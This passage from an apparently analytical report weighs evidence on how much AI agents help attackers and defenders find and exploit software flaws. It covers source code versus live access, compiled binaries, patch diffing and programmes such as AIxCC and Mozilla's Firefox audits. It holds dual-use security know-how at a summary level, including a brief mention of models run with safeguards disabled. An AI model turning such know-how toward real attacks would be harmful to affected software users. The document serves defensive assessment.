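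Other comparisons involve systems that differ even more. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) compares two versions of PentestGPT, an AI system for penetration testing. In the older version, a person worked with the model Kimi K2.5, while the newer one ran on its own with Claude Opus 4.8. As in RAND's studies, both the model and the design changed, so the researchers say the comparison cannot identify the cause of any improvement.

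The largest comparison is NeuroGrid, a contest that the training company Hack The Box held in November 2025. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026), 120 teams with AI agents and 958 human-only teams attempted the same 36 challenges. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times the human-only teams' rate overall but only 1.69 times among the top 5% of teams, which fits the larger gains for novices in RAND's trial. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, drew almost the opposite lesson from the same contest because he looked at how much teams completed in a given time. Both accounts can be right if agents let weaker teams solve more challenges and strong teams solve them faster.

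However, NeuroGrid had no separate chatbot group, and the teams with agents may have differed from the others in skill or preparation. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) reports that 17 of the top 25 teams at Hack The Box's 2026 contest had agents. The company does not claim that the agents caused their high rankings.

### Measuring what novices can do

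In early 2025, Lukošiūtė and Swanda complained in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that most tests concentrated on autonomous agents, when attackers were mainly using chatbots for tasks such as debugging code and answering technical questions. They judged that this use posed only a moderate risk. A chat-only trial was a sensible way to study the attackers they described.

RAND's chatbot trial is a poor guide to what novices can do when coding agents are easy to get. Real attackers can choose the most helpful form of AI available, and at least one apparently inexperienced attacker has already used coding agents with vague prompts, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). The trial may therefore have understated what novices could do with AI even at the time. It remains good evidence about chatbots, but developers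 and governments shouldn't use its small and uncertain effects to estimate the risk from the same models with tools.

Testing agents alone doesn't measure uplift either. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) recommends moving to fully autonomous tests, because mixing them with human-assisted ones makes comparisons between systems unreliable. That makes sense for ranking systems, but uplift also depends on what the person could have done without help. If almost no novices can complete a chain unaided and an agent nearly always can, the uplift for a novice who manages to start the agent is close to 100 percentage points. An expert who could have completed the chain anyway mainly saves time.

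Experts can still help when agents get stuck. In Tang and colleagues' study, the developers of the commercial agent had it retry the five challenges it had failed, this time with occasional human guidance. It solved two more, which would have moved it from second place to first. In one of them, the agent had used up its budget trying to open a program that needed a graphical display. A person with reverse engineering experience told it to study the code instead, which a novice might not have known to suggest.

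Human trials are also slow. RAND published its results four months after the trial ended, and by then the newer Claude models had solved the challenges. As a compromise, researchers could keep a trial's challenges private and run agents on them whenever a new model comes out, which cost RAND less than $20. They could then save human trials for questions they can't answer by running agents alone, such as whether novices can set up an agent and notice when it has gone wrong.

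AISI's more recent work leaves some of this open. In late 2026 two OpenAI models broke into its hardened simulated network without human help, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The network also had no defenders. Sperisen and colleagues point out that AI may also be making defenders more capable, and a test without defenders cannot measure how much that would offset the attackers' gain.

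## XBOW's tests: source code, the live site, or both

RAND's two studies differed in both their tools and their models. In spring 2026, XBOW, which sells automated penetration tests, made a more direct comparison by having the same model attack the same web applications with access to the source code, the live site or both. The agent did best with both. Losing the live site reduced its performance more than losing the source code, even though a careful reader could have found every flaw in the code.

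An agent that has to prove its findings seems to gain more from testing a running system than from reading its source code. XBOW's result should be treated with some caution, because both its scoring and its business favour live-site testing. Academic tests confirm that source code helps an agent that already has a running target, but estimates of the gain range from 4 to 34 percentage points.

### Real applications and a budget of 80 actions

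According to the XBOW post *Smaller Bites, Bigger Meals* (Ziegler, 2026), the test targets are open-source projects in which XBOW once found a real vulnerability. The company runs a copy of each project at the vulnerable version, so every new model is tested on the same set.

The agent can take up to 80 actions per target. An action is usually a short script, which can use ordinary commands or XBOW's own attack tools. To pass, the agent must produce an exploit that XBOW can validate, so a correct description of the flaw without a working exploit counts as a miss.

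This rule removes most, but not all, of the false alarms that made Heelan's search through Linux code laborious. XBOW (2025) admitted that its validator had wrongly accepted some of GPT-5's exploits for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run a script in another visitor's browser.

The limit on actions can also make comparisons between models misleading. When Ziegler first tested Claude Opus 4.7, it found noticeably fewer flaws than earlier models in the same number of actions. This was because it wrote shorter scripts that each did less. With the same number of tokens, it got further than Opus 4.6. Comparing one model with itself under different kinds of access mostly avoids this problem, although an agent with source code may use some of its actions reading the code.

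### From miss rates to odds

Ziegler reports in *GPT-5.5* (2026) that GPT-5 missed 40% of the known vulnerabilities, Opus 4.6 missed 18% and GPT-5.5 missed 10%. He doesn't say whether the agents had source code in these runs. They probably didn't, because he adds that GPT-5.5 did so well with source code that it "killed" the benchmark.

He often finds it more useful to compare models by their odds of discovery, which are the hit rate divided by the miss rate. If $m$ is the miss rate, then

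$$\text{odds} = \frac{1 - m}{m}$$

| Model | Miss rate | Hit rate | Odds of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40% | 60% | 1.5 to 1 |
| Opus 4.6 | 18% | 82% | 4.6 to 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 90% | 9 to 1 |

The hit rate rose by only 8 points from Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.5, but misses nearly halved, so the odds of a hit roughly doubled. This gain matters more to a defender who wants to find everything than to an attacker, who needs only one way in.

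GPT-5.5 without source code also did better than GPT-5 with it. XBOW was already reporting results with GPT-5 in August 2025, so about eight months of progress in models improved results more than access to source code had. Some of the gain may have come from operating websites better. In separate tests, GPT-5.5 logged in to target systems in about half as many steps as the next best model, and it continued with hopeless approaches half as often as earlier GPT models. Both improvements would leave the agent more of its 80 actions for the search.

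Source code is still useful. Defenders can use the newer model too, so they should compare GPT-5.5 with the code to GPT-5.5 without it. It did better with the code, but the benchmark can no longer measure the difference well because GPT-5.5 finds nearly everything, which leaves little room for improvement.

Source code also widened the lead of Anthropic's Mythos Preview over Opus 4.6. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6 when neither had the code, and 55% fewer when both did. Whatever Opus 4.6's miss rate, these reductions multiply the odds of discovery by at least $1/(1-0.42)$, or about 1.7, without the code and by at least 2.2 with it.

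These percentages compare two models, so they don't show how much the code helped either one. They do show that it helped Mythos Preview more. If a fraction $r$ of Opus 4.6's misses remained once it had the code, the fraction that remained for Mythos Preview was

$$r \times \frac{1 - 0.55}{1 - 0.42} \approx 0.78\,r$$

For example, if the code halved Opus 4.6's misses, it cut those of Mythos Preview by about 61%.

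Mythos Preview also cost about five times as much as an Opus model. Ziegler found that it was not the best model on the benchmark at equal estimated cost. SecurityWeek's *Mythos Proves Potent in Vulnerability Discovery, Less Convincing Elsewhere* reports that GPT-5.5 also beat it at a fixed number of tokens, but Ziegler's text describes Mythos Preview as the most precise model token for token.

### Taking away the site or the code

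Ziegler then tested whether Mythos Preview could produce exploits from the code alone. Because of how XBOW collects its targets, every flaw in the benchmark is visible in the application's own code, which should have made it easier to work without the live site. The model still did worse without the site than without the code, and losing the site hurt other models' results even more. Ziegler does not give miss rates for the separate conditions.

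| | With source code | Without source code |
|---|---|---|
| With the live site | Best results; Mythos Preview missed 55% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6 | Second best; Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6. Miss rates, probably for this condition: GPT-5 40%, Opus 4.6 18%, GPT-5.5 10% |
| Without the live site | Third; other models lost even more than Mythos Preview | Nothing to examine |

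This is partly due to the scoring. An agent with only the code has to write a working exploit without trying it, so it cannot correct mistakes like the one the debugger exposed in the Naptime log. With a website, the agent can get even more wrong, such as how the login works or which features the owner has switched on. XBOW's agents may therefore have found many flaws in the code that they could not prove, and the benchmark would have counted these as misses.

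The choice of targets probably favours the live site too. XBOW, whose business is testing live sites, picked projects in which it had already found flaws. The benchmark was therefore less likely to include flaws with no visible signs from outside, which are the ones source code should help most to find.

However, the benchmark may understate how much live access helps in practice. Ziegler points out that many real vulnerabilities come from configuration, or from the way an application combines components that are safe on their own. These can be hard or impossible to see in the application's code, and the benchmark leaves them out.

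It is also unclear how much the agents already knew about the code they weren't given. The applications are open source and their flaws were already public, so a model could have learned about either in training. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* says that language models do best on software similar to what they were trained on, such as popular open-source projects, and are likely to do worse on medical device firmware or custom financial systems. An agent attacking a clinic's private booking program from outside would probably do worse than XBOW's figures suggest.

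XBOW has an obvious commercial interest in these findings. Ziegler calls the importance of live access "the XBOW value proposition". Six weeks after the first GPT-5.5 results, the company added the model to its product, and Ford (2026), in *GPT-5.5 and XBOW*, promoted it with figures from the same benchmark. The results may well be right, but the benchmark is internal, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the test.

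### Aikido's customers

Aikido, another company that sells AI penetration tests, argues for giving AI testers access to source code. Brown's *Why code access drives higher ROI in AI Pentesting* compares white-box and grey-box tests across more than 1,000 engagements. The white-box tests found seven times as many high and critical vulnerabilities and needed 15 agent launches per finding, compared with 31 for the grey-box tests.

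The gap varied by type of flaw. Brown reports that coverage with the code was five times deeper for broken access control, where users can reach data or actions that should be off limits, and three times deeper for errors in login logic. Only the white-box tests found server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests on their behalf.

Aikido's results are consistent with XBOW's, since both companies found more with the code than without it. XBOW took away either the code or the site, whereas both groups of Aikido's customers presumably had a running application to test, so Aikido's comparison was about what the code added.

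However, Aikido compared different customers with different software. A company that hands over its code may have a larger application or a bigger testing budget, or may already suspect a problem. A company that bought its software may have no code to hand over. Differences like these could produce a large gap in findings even if the agents gained nothing from the code. They could also hide part of the benefit of having the code, for example if companies with good security habits are more willing to share it and have fewer flaws to find.

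The two groups of tests may not have involved equal effort either. If the sevenfold ratio held for findings of every severity, a white-box test would have used about 3.4 times as many agent launches in total ($7 \times 15 / 31$). White-box tests needed fewer launches per finding, which suggests that the code made agents more productive, but the sevenfold ratio may also partly reflect more searching.

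### The same targets with and without code

For a cleaner comparison, David and Gervais (2026), in *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, wrote 20 small programs, each with one flaw. Half were web services in Python and half were network services in C. The agent could always reach the running service, and only its access to the source code varied. Across 600 runs, agents found and proved the flaw 67.0% of the time with the source code and 32.7% without it.

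Averaging their results for each target shows that the two kinds of service differed a great deal.

| Targets | With source code | Without source code |
|---|---|---|
| Ten web services | 88% | 61% |
| Ten C services | 46% | 5% |

On two of the web services, with textbook flaws in a database query and a file download, agents succeeded in every run with or without the code. On another, which checked login tokens badly, access to the code raised the success rate from 40% to 100%. One of the C services had a privileged password written into its source. Agents that could read the code used the password in 73% of runs, while agents without the code never found it.

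For one web service that let users open other people's accounts, the success rate was 73% with the source code and 67% without it. For another with missing access checks, the rates were 53% and 20%. Both flaws are forms of broken access control, so the fivefold gap that Brown reports for this kind of flaw does not hold generally.

Agents with the code also recognised some flaws they could not exploit. This happened in 49 runs, all on four of the C services, where no agent produced a working exploit. A benchmark that counts only proven exploits, like XBOW's, would give no credit for these runs.

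Extra attempts partly made up for the lack of source code. A single agent without the code succeeded in 33% of runs. When three agents worked separately and the system kept the best result, the success rate rose to 53%, still below the 68% that a single agent achieved with the code. With the code, using three agents added only about 7 percentage points.

*Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) suggests why the code is so useful. It tested five open-source agents on web applications with known vulnerabilities. The agents exploited up to 90% of the vulnerabilities when given an accurate description of the flaw, but found only about half when they had to search from outside. Source code gives an agent another way to look for them.

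David and Gervais tested programs of only 15 to 44 lines each, so an agent could take in a whole program at once. They also used models that were no longer the strongest (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2). The same experiment on large applications with newer models could give quite different results.

*MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this. It tested five agents, with models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 13 real Android apps. Each agent attacked either through a malicious app on the victim's phone or from elsewhere with an ordinary user account. Hidden checks then tested whether the attack had broken a security rule, for example by getting a home automation system to accept a false location for its owner's phone.

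Source code raised the success rate slightly, from 28.8% to 32.8%. Each agent had two tries and succeeded if either worked. The agents found 17 different flaws with the code and 12 without it. Seven turned up only with the code and two only without it.

The gap may have been small because the agents without source code still had the compiled app. The researchers had obfuscated it (made it harder to read), but the agents could examine it with standard tools. XBOW's agents had much less to work with when they could only use the live site. Nearly all the benefit of source code came in attacks from outside the phone, where it raised successes from 10 to 14 out of 60. In attacks through a malicious app, it raised them from 26 to 27 out of 65.

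Most of the flaws Zhang and colleagues found were previously unknown, so the agents were less likely to have memorised them than in XBOW's test. But the researchers say their figures do not isolate the effect of source code. They could not rule out that models had memorised the apps' code, and agents with the source also had unrestricted internet access. Three of the five agents did better overall with source code, but the two Claude agents, which refused in 25% and 42% of their recorded runs, did not. With only 13 apps, a 4-point difference could also easily come from the choice of apps.

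### What each side has

A software company can give an agent both the code and a running copy of its product. It can let the agent fail thousands of times without setting off an alarm, and it can use the code to fix what the agent finds. Brown says that an AI system with code access can go from a finding to a proposed fix in hours, which used to take weeks.

An outside attacker usually starts with access to the live site and perhaps an ordinary account. If XBOW's ranking holds beyond these tests, that access is more useful than the source code. Keeping code private still seems to make an attack harder, but a better model or more attempts can make up for some of the missing information. On a real site, more attempts also give the owner more chances to notice the attack, which these tests did not measure.

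With open-source software, the attacker also has the code. They can install their own copy and develop an exploit there, so for many purposes they have both kinds of access before they touch the victim's site. But they don't know how the victim has configured the software.

Defenders, unlike attackers, also have to avoid damaging the site, which a careless script can do. Ziegler gave several models borderline scripts and asked which were safe to run on a target. Mythos Preview judged 77.8% correctly, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6. The small model Haiku 4.5 reached 90.1%, although XBOW had tuned the instructions for it. Testing on a copy of the site avoids most of the danger, but the copy may be configured differently.

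Some defenders don't have the source code either. The clinic from the earlier example may have bought its booking program from a supplier that keeps the code private. The clinic could then test the program only from outside, much as an attacker would, and would depend on the supplier for white-box tests.

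## Compiled programs and patches: finding flaws without source code

A supplier can keep the source code of the clinic's booking program private, but if the program runs on the clinic's own computers, the clinic has a compiled copy, and so does anyone else who buys or downloads it. Anyone with a copy can take it apart, run it as often as they like and compare each update with the previous version.

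Bruce Schneier's April 2026 essay *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* lists five unknowns about AI and cybersecurity. The first is how well AI can find flaws in closed-source commercial software. Schneier expected AI tools to be able to do this soon with only a shipped copy of the software.

He was right about Windows, at least. Agents have since found well over a hundred unfixed flaws in its compiled code. Keeping source code secret still seems to make flaws harder to find, though nobody has measured by how much. Secrecy gives less protection once a patch comes out, because the patch shows where the old version was wrong.

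### What compilation removes

When a compiler turns source code into machine code, it discards the comments, most names and most types (records of what kind of data each variable holds). It also rearranges the code for speed, for example by copying a short function into every place that uses it. Suppliers often "strip" the result, deleting the names that a debugger would use.

Analysts have two main tools for working backwards. A disassembler turns the numbers into readable instructions, and a decompiler then makes an informed guess at source code that could have produced them. The line of the booking program that copies a patient's name might look like this:

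```
Source code:   strcpy(booking->patient_name, name);  // save the name
Machine code:  48 83 c7 10 e8 b3 f2 ff ff
Disassembled:  add  rdi, 0x10
               call strcpy
Decompiled:    strcpy((char *)(param_1 + 0x10), param_2);
```

The decompiled line still shows a copy with no length check, but `patient_name` has become "16 bytes into `param_1`" (0x10 is hexadecimal for 16). An analyst has to work out from the rest of the program that the space holds 64 characters. The name `strcpy` survives only because the program looks up the copying function by name in a shared library.

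Decompilers also make mistakes. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) warns that decompiled code can recompile but behave differently from the original, so it may lack a real flaw or contain a false one. Free decompilers can fail on programs written in some languages. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) tried a 50 MB web server written in Go. The free decompiler Ghidra took 40 minutes to load it and returned incorrect data, while the commercial tool IDA Pro took five minutes and produced usable code.

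### Unknown flaws in closed-source software

Anthropic's researchers had Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from stripped programs. They then gave the model the reconstruction and the original, and asked it to find flaws and check them against the original. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems, including some in phone firmware that let the researchers take full control of the phone. Ziegler also found that the model did well on unusual firmware.

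Anthropic published this account on the same day as Schneier's essay. Outsiders can check little of it. None of the closed-source flaws had a public patch yet, so Carlini and colleagues withheld the details. They also gave no success rate, cost or number of false alarms for this work.

Academic tests on Windows provide firmer evidence. Lee, Kim and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries*, tested agents on 20 components of Windows services that together contained 64 vulnerable functions. ("COTS" means commercial off-the-shelf.) Many of the flaws arise when two requests use the same data at once, as in the Linux logoff flaw that Heelan found with o3. The researchers' own agent, SLYP, identified all 64 functions. OpenAI's Codex identified 61 and Claude Code 49, while the best conventional analysis program found at most 35 and raised many false alarms.

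However, SLYP proved the flaw in 67.5% of cases by producing a crash that a debugger confirmed, while the two ordinary coding agents proved none. The agents became competitive once Lee and colleagues gave them SLYP's tools for exploring programs and debugging them on a live Windows system. Special tools made a much larger difference here than in most of the recent tests that followed Naptime, probably because a plain shell helps less with a closed Windows service than with a small Linux program. The project also reported 39 previously unknown flaws to Microsoft, which paid $203,000 in rewards.

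In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the same group removed the remaining hints. Each agent received one component of the Windows kernel, a disassembler and a debugger, and had to find any flaw that an ordinary user could trigger. Over 204 runs, the agents found flaws in all 12 components. Of the flaws they found, 146 still crashed a version of Windows released nine months later, so Microsoft had not fixed them by then. The model fees came to $53,500, or about $370 per unfixed flaw.

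Some of these flaws may be of little use to an attacker, because the benchmark counted any crash caused by a real defect, even if the crash gave no control over the computer. Memorisation explains few of the findings. In the comparison between models, Kim and colleagues calculated that at most 11% could reflect an update that was public before the model's training ended or before the model was released.

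### False alarms

The Windows researchers could check a reported flaw by crashing the system. A backdoor, a hidden way in that someone added deliberately, does not cause a crash, so an agent has to judge whether the code has a legitimate purpose.

Grabowski and colleagues, who work with the software company Quesma, added backdoors to open-source network programs, compiled and stripped them, and gave the binaries to agents with free reverse engineering tools. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49% of the backdoors. The researchers had not tried hard to hide them and thought a skilled person would spot them fairly easily. In programs with no backdoor, the models reported a backdoor or some other nonexistent problem 28% of the time.

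In one test, the program executed commands hidden in a network message. Opus 4.6 found the function responsible and identified that it ran commands, but treated this as a normal feature and never checked where the commands came from. Gemini 3 Pro made the opposite mistake and described in detail a nonexistent backdoor in the handling of a setting. The real source code only reads that setting as a number.

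Later results in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* show that models differ in how they trade missed backdoors against false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% with a false-alarm rate of 17%, while a version of GPT-5.2 found 46% with no false alarms. Even a fairly low rate causes trouble when backdoors are rare. If a fraction $b$ of programs contain one, and a model detects a fraction $d$ of these but also flags a fraction $f$ of clean programs, the share of its alarms that are real is

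$$\frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

If one program in 1,000 had a backdoor, Gemini's rates would produce about 350 false alarms for each real one. GPT-5.2 would do far better if its false-alarm rate really were zero, but Quesma's benchmark has only 33 tasks, too few to establish that. Grabowski and colleagues think practical malware detection needs a false-alarm rate below 0.001%.

Rare flaws also make it hard to interpret results for models that simply label code as vulnerable or safe. *VulDec* (2026) covers models trained to decompile programs and then classify the output. They reached a macro F1-score of 0.61 on a test set in which 3% of the samples were vulnerable. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of flaws found:

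$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The macro score averages the F1 for vulnerable code and the F1 for safe code. A classifier that labelled everything safe would score 0.98 for safe code and 0 for vulnerable code, giving a macro score of 0.49. If *VulDec*'s models also scored about 0.98 for safe code, their score for vulnerable code was only about 0.24. A system like this could suggest where to look, but it would need something like SLYP's debugger to confirm that the flaws were real.

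### What the source code would have added

The best way to measure how much keeping source code secret protects software would be to test one model on the same flaws in source code, decompiled code and machine code, with the same tools each time. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

Kim and colleagues never gave GPT-6 Sol the source code, but they measured how other information and tools affected the number of flaws it found. Microsoft publishes symbol files that name many of the functions in Windows. Without these files, the model found 37% fewer flaws, so names alone help considerably, and a supplier that strips them from its programs makes an agent's work noticeably harder. Without a disassembler, the model found 67% fewer flaws, even though it still had a shell and could write its own scripts. It found about a fifth more flaws with commercial disassemblers than with Ghidra.

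In the Android tests by Zhang and colleagues, which compared source code with compiled apps, having the source helped only slightly. But compiled Android apps usually keep more of their original structure than stripped machine code does, so source code could well help more with other programs.

Schneier's question remains partly open. AI agents can find flaws in important closed-source software from a shipped copy, at a cost many attackers and defenders can afford. But Windows is unusually well documented and has published symbols, and there is less public evidence about stripped or deliberately scrambled commercial programs. Schneier particularly worried about connected devices such as cameras, cars and power-grid equipment, whose software tends to be poor and hard to update. Anthropic's and XBOW's remarks on firmware are too brief to show how exposed these devices are.

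### How a patch gives the flaw away

Carlini and colleagues call a patch "a roadmap to the bug". When the clinic's supplier fixes the booking program, the new version differs from the old one by a length check just before the copy. Someone who compares the two versions can use that change to locate the mistake without searching the whole program.

In practice, an update usually contains many changes besides the security fix. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) includes 100 tasks built from real flaws in open-source projects, and the typical update in these tasks changed about 1,000 lines of source code. Agents received the old and new programs in compiled, stripped form, with no description of the flaw. Codex with GPT-5.6 triggered the right flaw in 88% of tasks and produced a working exploit in 20%. Claude Code with Opus 5 triggered the flaw in 85% and produced an exploit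 in 6%, while Kimi K3 triggered it in 64% and produced no working exploits.

To measure how much the patch helped, Wijayadi and colleagues ran Codex on 20 tasks with and without the patched version. With it, Codex triggered 90% of the flaws, up from 55%, and exploited 25%, up from 10%. The second increase is only three tasks, so it could be luck. The agent can also use the patched program to check its inputs, since one that crashes the old version but not the new one has probably hit the flaw that the patch fixes. In some cases the agent decided that the patched flaw was too weak to exploit and found a better one elsewhere in the old version.

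Adding a written description of the flaw didn't help Codex. On 50 tasks where it already had both the unpatched and patched versions of the program, its exploit rate was 20% with a description and 24% without. A supplier that leaves the details out of its security notice may therefore gain little if it has to publish the patch anyway.

Other researchers started from public source-code patches, which are easier to read than compiled ones. Their costs are not directly comparable, as the table shows.

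| Test | Starting point | Exploits produced | Time and model fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Public flaws and fixes in Linux | More than half of about 40 attempts | Two selected cases: half a day and under $1,000; under a day and under $2,000 |
| Shehada and Qian | Public Linux patches, tried on Android | 17 from 152 candidate flaws | Median for successes: 14.3 hours and $321 |
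| Wijayadi and colleagues | Compiled old and new versions | 20 from 100 tasks (Codex) | Average for all tasks: 2.1 hours and $28 |

Each working exploit Codex produced in CyberBinGym cost about $140, including failed attempts ($28.11 / 0.20). The target programs lacked some standard protections. When the researchers turned these on and repeated the 20 tasks that Codex had solved, it still triggered 15 of the flaws but exploited only two. The researchers also ran the models with safeguards disabled, which ordinary customers cannot do.

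*Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) has neither limitation. It used publicly available models, left Android's normal protections on, and required the exploits to start from an ordinary app. After adaptation, 12 of 14 trials on real Google Pixel phones succeeded. The median cost of $321 excludes money spent on flaws that the agents failed to exploit, so an attacker would have to budget more.

The phones stayed vulnerable for much longer than it took to write an exploit. Linux fixes become public before Google builds them into Android, and in the eight cases Shehada and Qian could measure, they took a median of 181 days to reach Pixel phones. Only three of the 17 exploited flaws appeared in Android's security bulletins, so anyone using the bulletins to decide what was urgent would have missed most of the flaws.

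A closed-source supplier can avoid this delay by releasing its fix to customers at the same time as outsiders first see it. The remaining gap is the time customers take to install the fix. According to Carlini and colleagues, turning a public fix into an exploit has historically taken a skilled researcher days or weeks. They recommend automatic updates where possible and tighter installation deadlines elsewhere, since a clinic that tests every update for a month can no longer count on attackers needing that long.

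### Programs that stay on the owner's servers

If the supplier instead runs the booking program on its own servers and patients reach it through a website, an outsider has neither the source code nor a compiled copy, and so cannot decompile the program or compare its old and new versions. When the supplier fixes the server, every clinic gets the fix at once.

Without a copy of the program, an agent has to work from the program's responses. This can be much harder, as it was with the small C services in David and Gervais's tests. Schneier makes the related point that when an AI writes software for a single organisation, outsiders will usually have no copy to analyse.

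This is also why closing a public code repository, as Cal.com and NHS England decided to do, protects a hosted service more than a program that people can download. Even for a hosted service, it protects only the code that stays on the server. Attackers can still download a clinic's phone app and the code that its website sends to each visitor's browser. The server probably also uses open-source libraries, which Schneier expects attackers to target most because flaws are easier to find in source code.

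## Project Glasswing and the AI Cyber Challenge: defenders audit their own code

Software makers have an advantage over outsiders who obtain their source code, because they can fix the flaws they find. Since April 2026, some have also had a stronger AI model than most attackers could get. Two programmes set out to use these advantages. In the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA concluded in August 2025, automated systems found 54 and patched 43 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 flaws in their own systems in about four months.

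Developers have not fixed flaws as quickly as AI has found them. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 flaws in a single release, but by November 2026 open-source maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Auditing with AI probably favours defenders who can fix their software and update their users quickly. It may temporarily increase the risk for other defenders, because attackers' models are likely to find many of the same flaws.

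### What the owner of the code has

Suppose the supplier of the clinic's booking program uses an agent to look for flaws in it. The agent can use the build system (the scripts and settings that turn source code into a running program) to make a version that reports memory errors, as Glazunov and Brand did for Naptime. A supplier's test that books an appointment shows the agent how to reach the code behind the booking form, and running all the tests after a fix can reveal whether the fix broke something else. Once the agent finds the missing length check, the supplier can add it to the version that every clinic installs.

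Outsiders can do much of this with open-source software such as Firefox. But only Mozilla can change the version that other people use, and it has some information that outsiders lack. Thomas reports in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that Mozilla keeps some tests for fixed flaws confidential until it has distributed the fix, because such a test can show how to trigger the flaw. Early access to a strong model is another advantage, but only until attackers can get a similar one.

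### Finding and patching without people

The AI Cyber Challenge tested whether software could both find and patch flaws without human help. DARPA ran the contest over two years with ARPA-H, a US health research agency. *SoK* (2026), an academic study of the contest, describes the entries as fully autonomous systems that used language models on real C and Java projects. Seven teams reached the final, where their systems searched 54 million lines of code.

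DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 86% of the planted flaws and patched 68%, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinals a year earlier. DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70 and later corrected it to 63, so older reports have lower percentages. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java and six in C. They produced patches for 11 of these, all in Java, according to the results slides in DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

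Teams submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes, and DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per successful task. A task could be a proof that a flaw exists, a patch, an assessment of a bug report or a bundle of these. The seven teams spent about $359,000 in the final and patched 43 planted and 11 real flaws between them, which is about $6,600 per patched flaw. The cost per flaw overstates what a single company would pay, since seven teams were searching the same code.

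Only $82,000 of the $359,000 went on language models. The rest paid for ordinary computing, presumably including a lot of fuzzing. Fuzzing is a form of dynamic analysis, which means running a program to see how it behaves. Static analysis examines the code without running it, for example to trace whether a visitor's text can reach an unsafe copying routine. Andrew Carney, who managed the contest for DARPA, told Cybersecurity Dive that the teams had combined language models with both kinds of analysis.

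A fuzzer can try millions of inputs with little compute, but it may never generate one that passes a complicated check early in the program. A model can read the check and write an input that passes it, and the fuzzer can start from that input. If the program then crashes, the system can use the input that caused the crash to test its patch.

The teams relied on traditional methods to different degrees. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* reports that the top two, Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits, used methods such as fuzzing, while third-placed Theori relied mostly on models. One of Theori's leaders said that its system would still work with only its AI components. Theori also spent the least per patched flaw. Fuzzing may have helped the top two teams finish ahead, but a system could evidently do well without depending on it.

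The contest scored entries automatically, but a patch for real software also has to satisfy its maintainers. DARPA and ARPA-H therefore offered the finalists another $1.4 million to apply their systems to software in use. When this phase ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and the government had awarded $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

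### Firefox: from 22 fixes to 271

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes early experiments in which models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 read risky code without running it and raised too many false alarms. Results improved greatly once models could write and run tests. A joint project with Anthropic, using Claude Opus 4.6, led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla then built its own scaffold on top of its existing fuzzing systems.

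Mozilla ran many agents at once, each on a temporary virtual machine with one file to examine. It essentially told each agent that there was a bug in that part of the code and asked it to find the bug and build a test for it. The agent could run its test and drop a theory that turned out to be wrong. Mozilla also had to remove duplicates, judge how serious each bug was and get the fixes into a release. It says other projects can reuse the scaffold but must adapt these other steps to their own program.

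The right to change the code helped with finding flaws as well as fixing them. Firefox runs each website in a sandboxed process, so an attacker usually needs one flaw to take over that process and another to escape from it. An agent looking for escapes could alter the sandboxed process's code so that it behaved as if an attacker already controlled it. The agent could then test an escape without first finding a way to take over the process.

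Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 flaws that Mozilla had found with Mythos Preview. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. One flaw, which fuzzers had missed for years, was in the code that lays out tables. A table with more than 65,535 rows could overflow the field that stored the row count. Another flaw was 20 years old.

Mozilla bases a high rating on signs such as the type of memory error, and generally doesn't build an exploit to check. It assumes an attacker could exploit any such flaw with enough effort, so a high rating doesn't mean that someone could have taken over a computer with that flaw alone.

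In all, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mozilla's breakdown by source is below. The middle three groups are only roughly equal in size.

| How the bug was found | Fixes in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other models in the same scaffold | about 37 |
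| Fuzzing and other techniques | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

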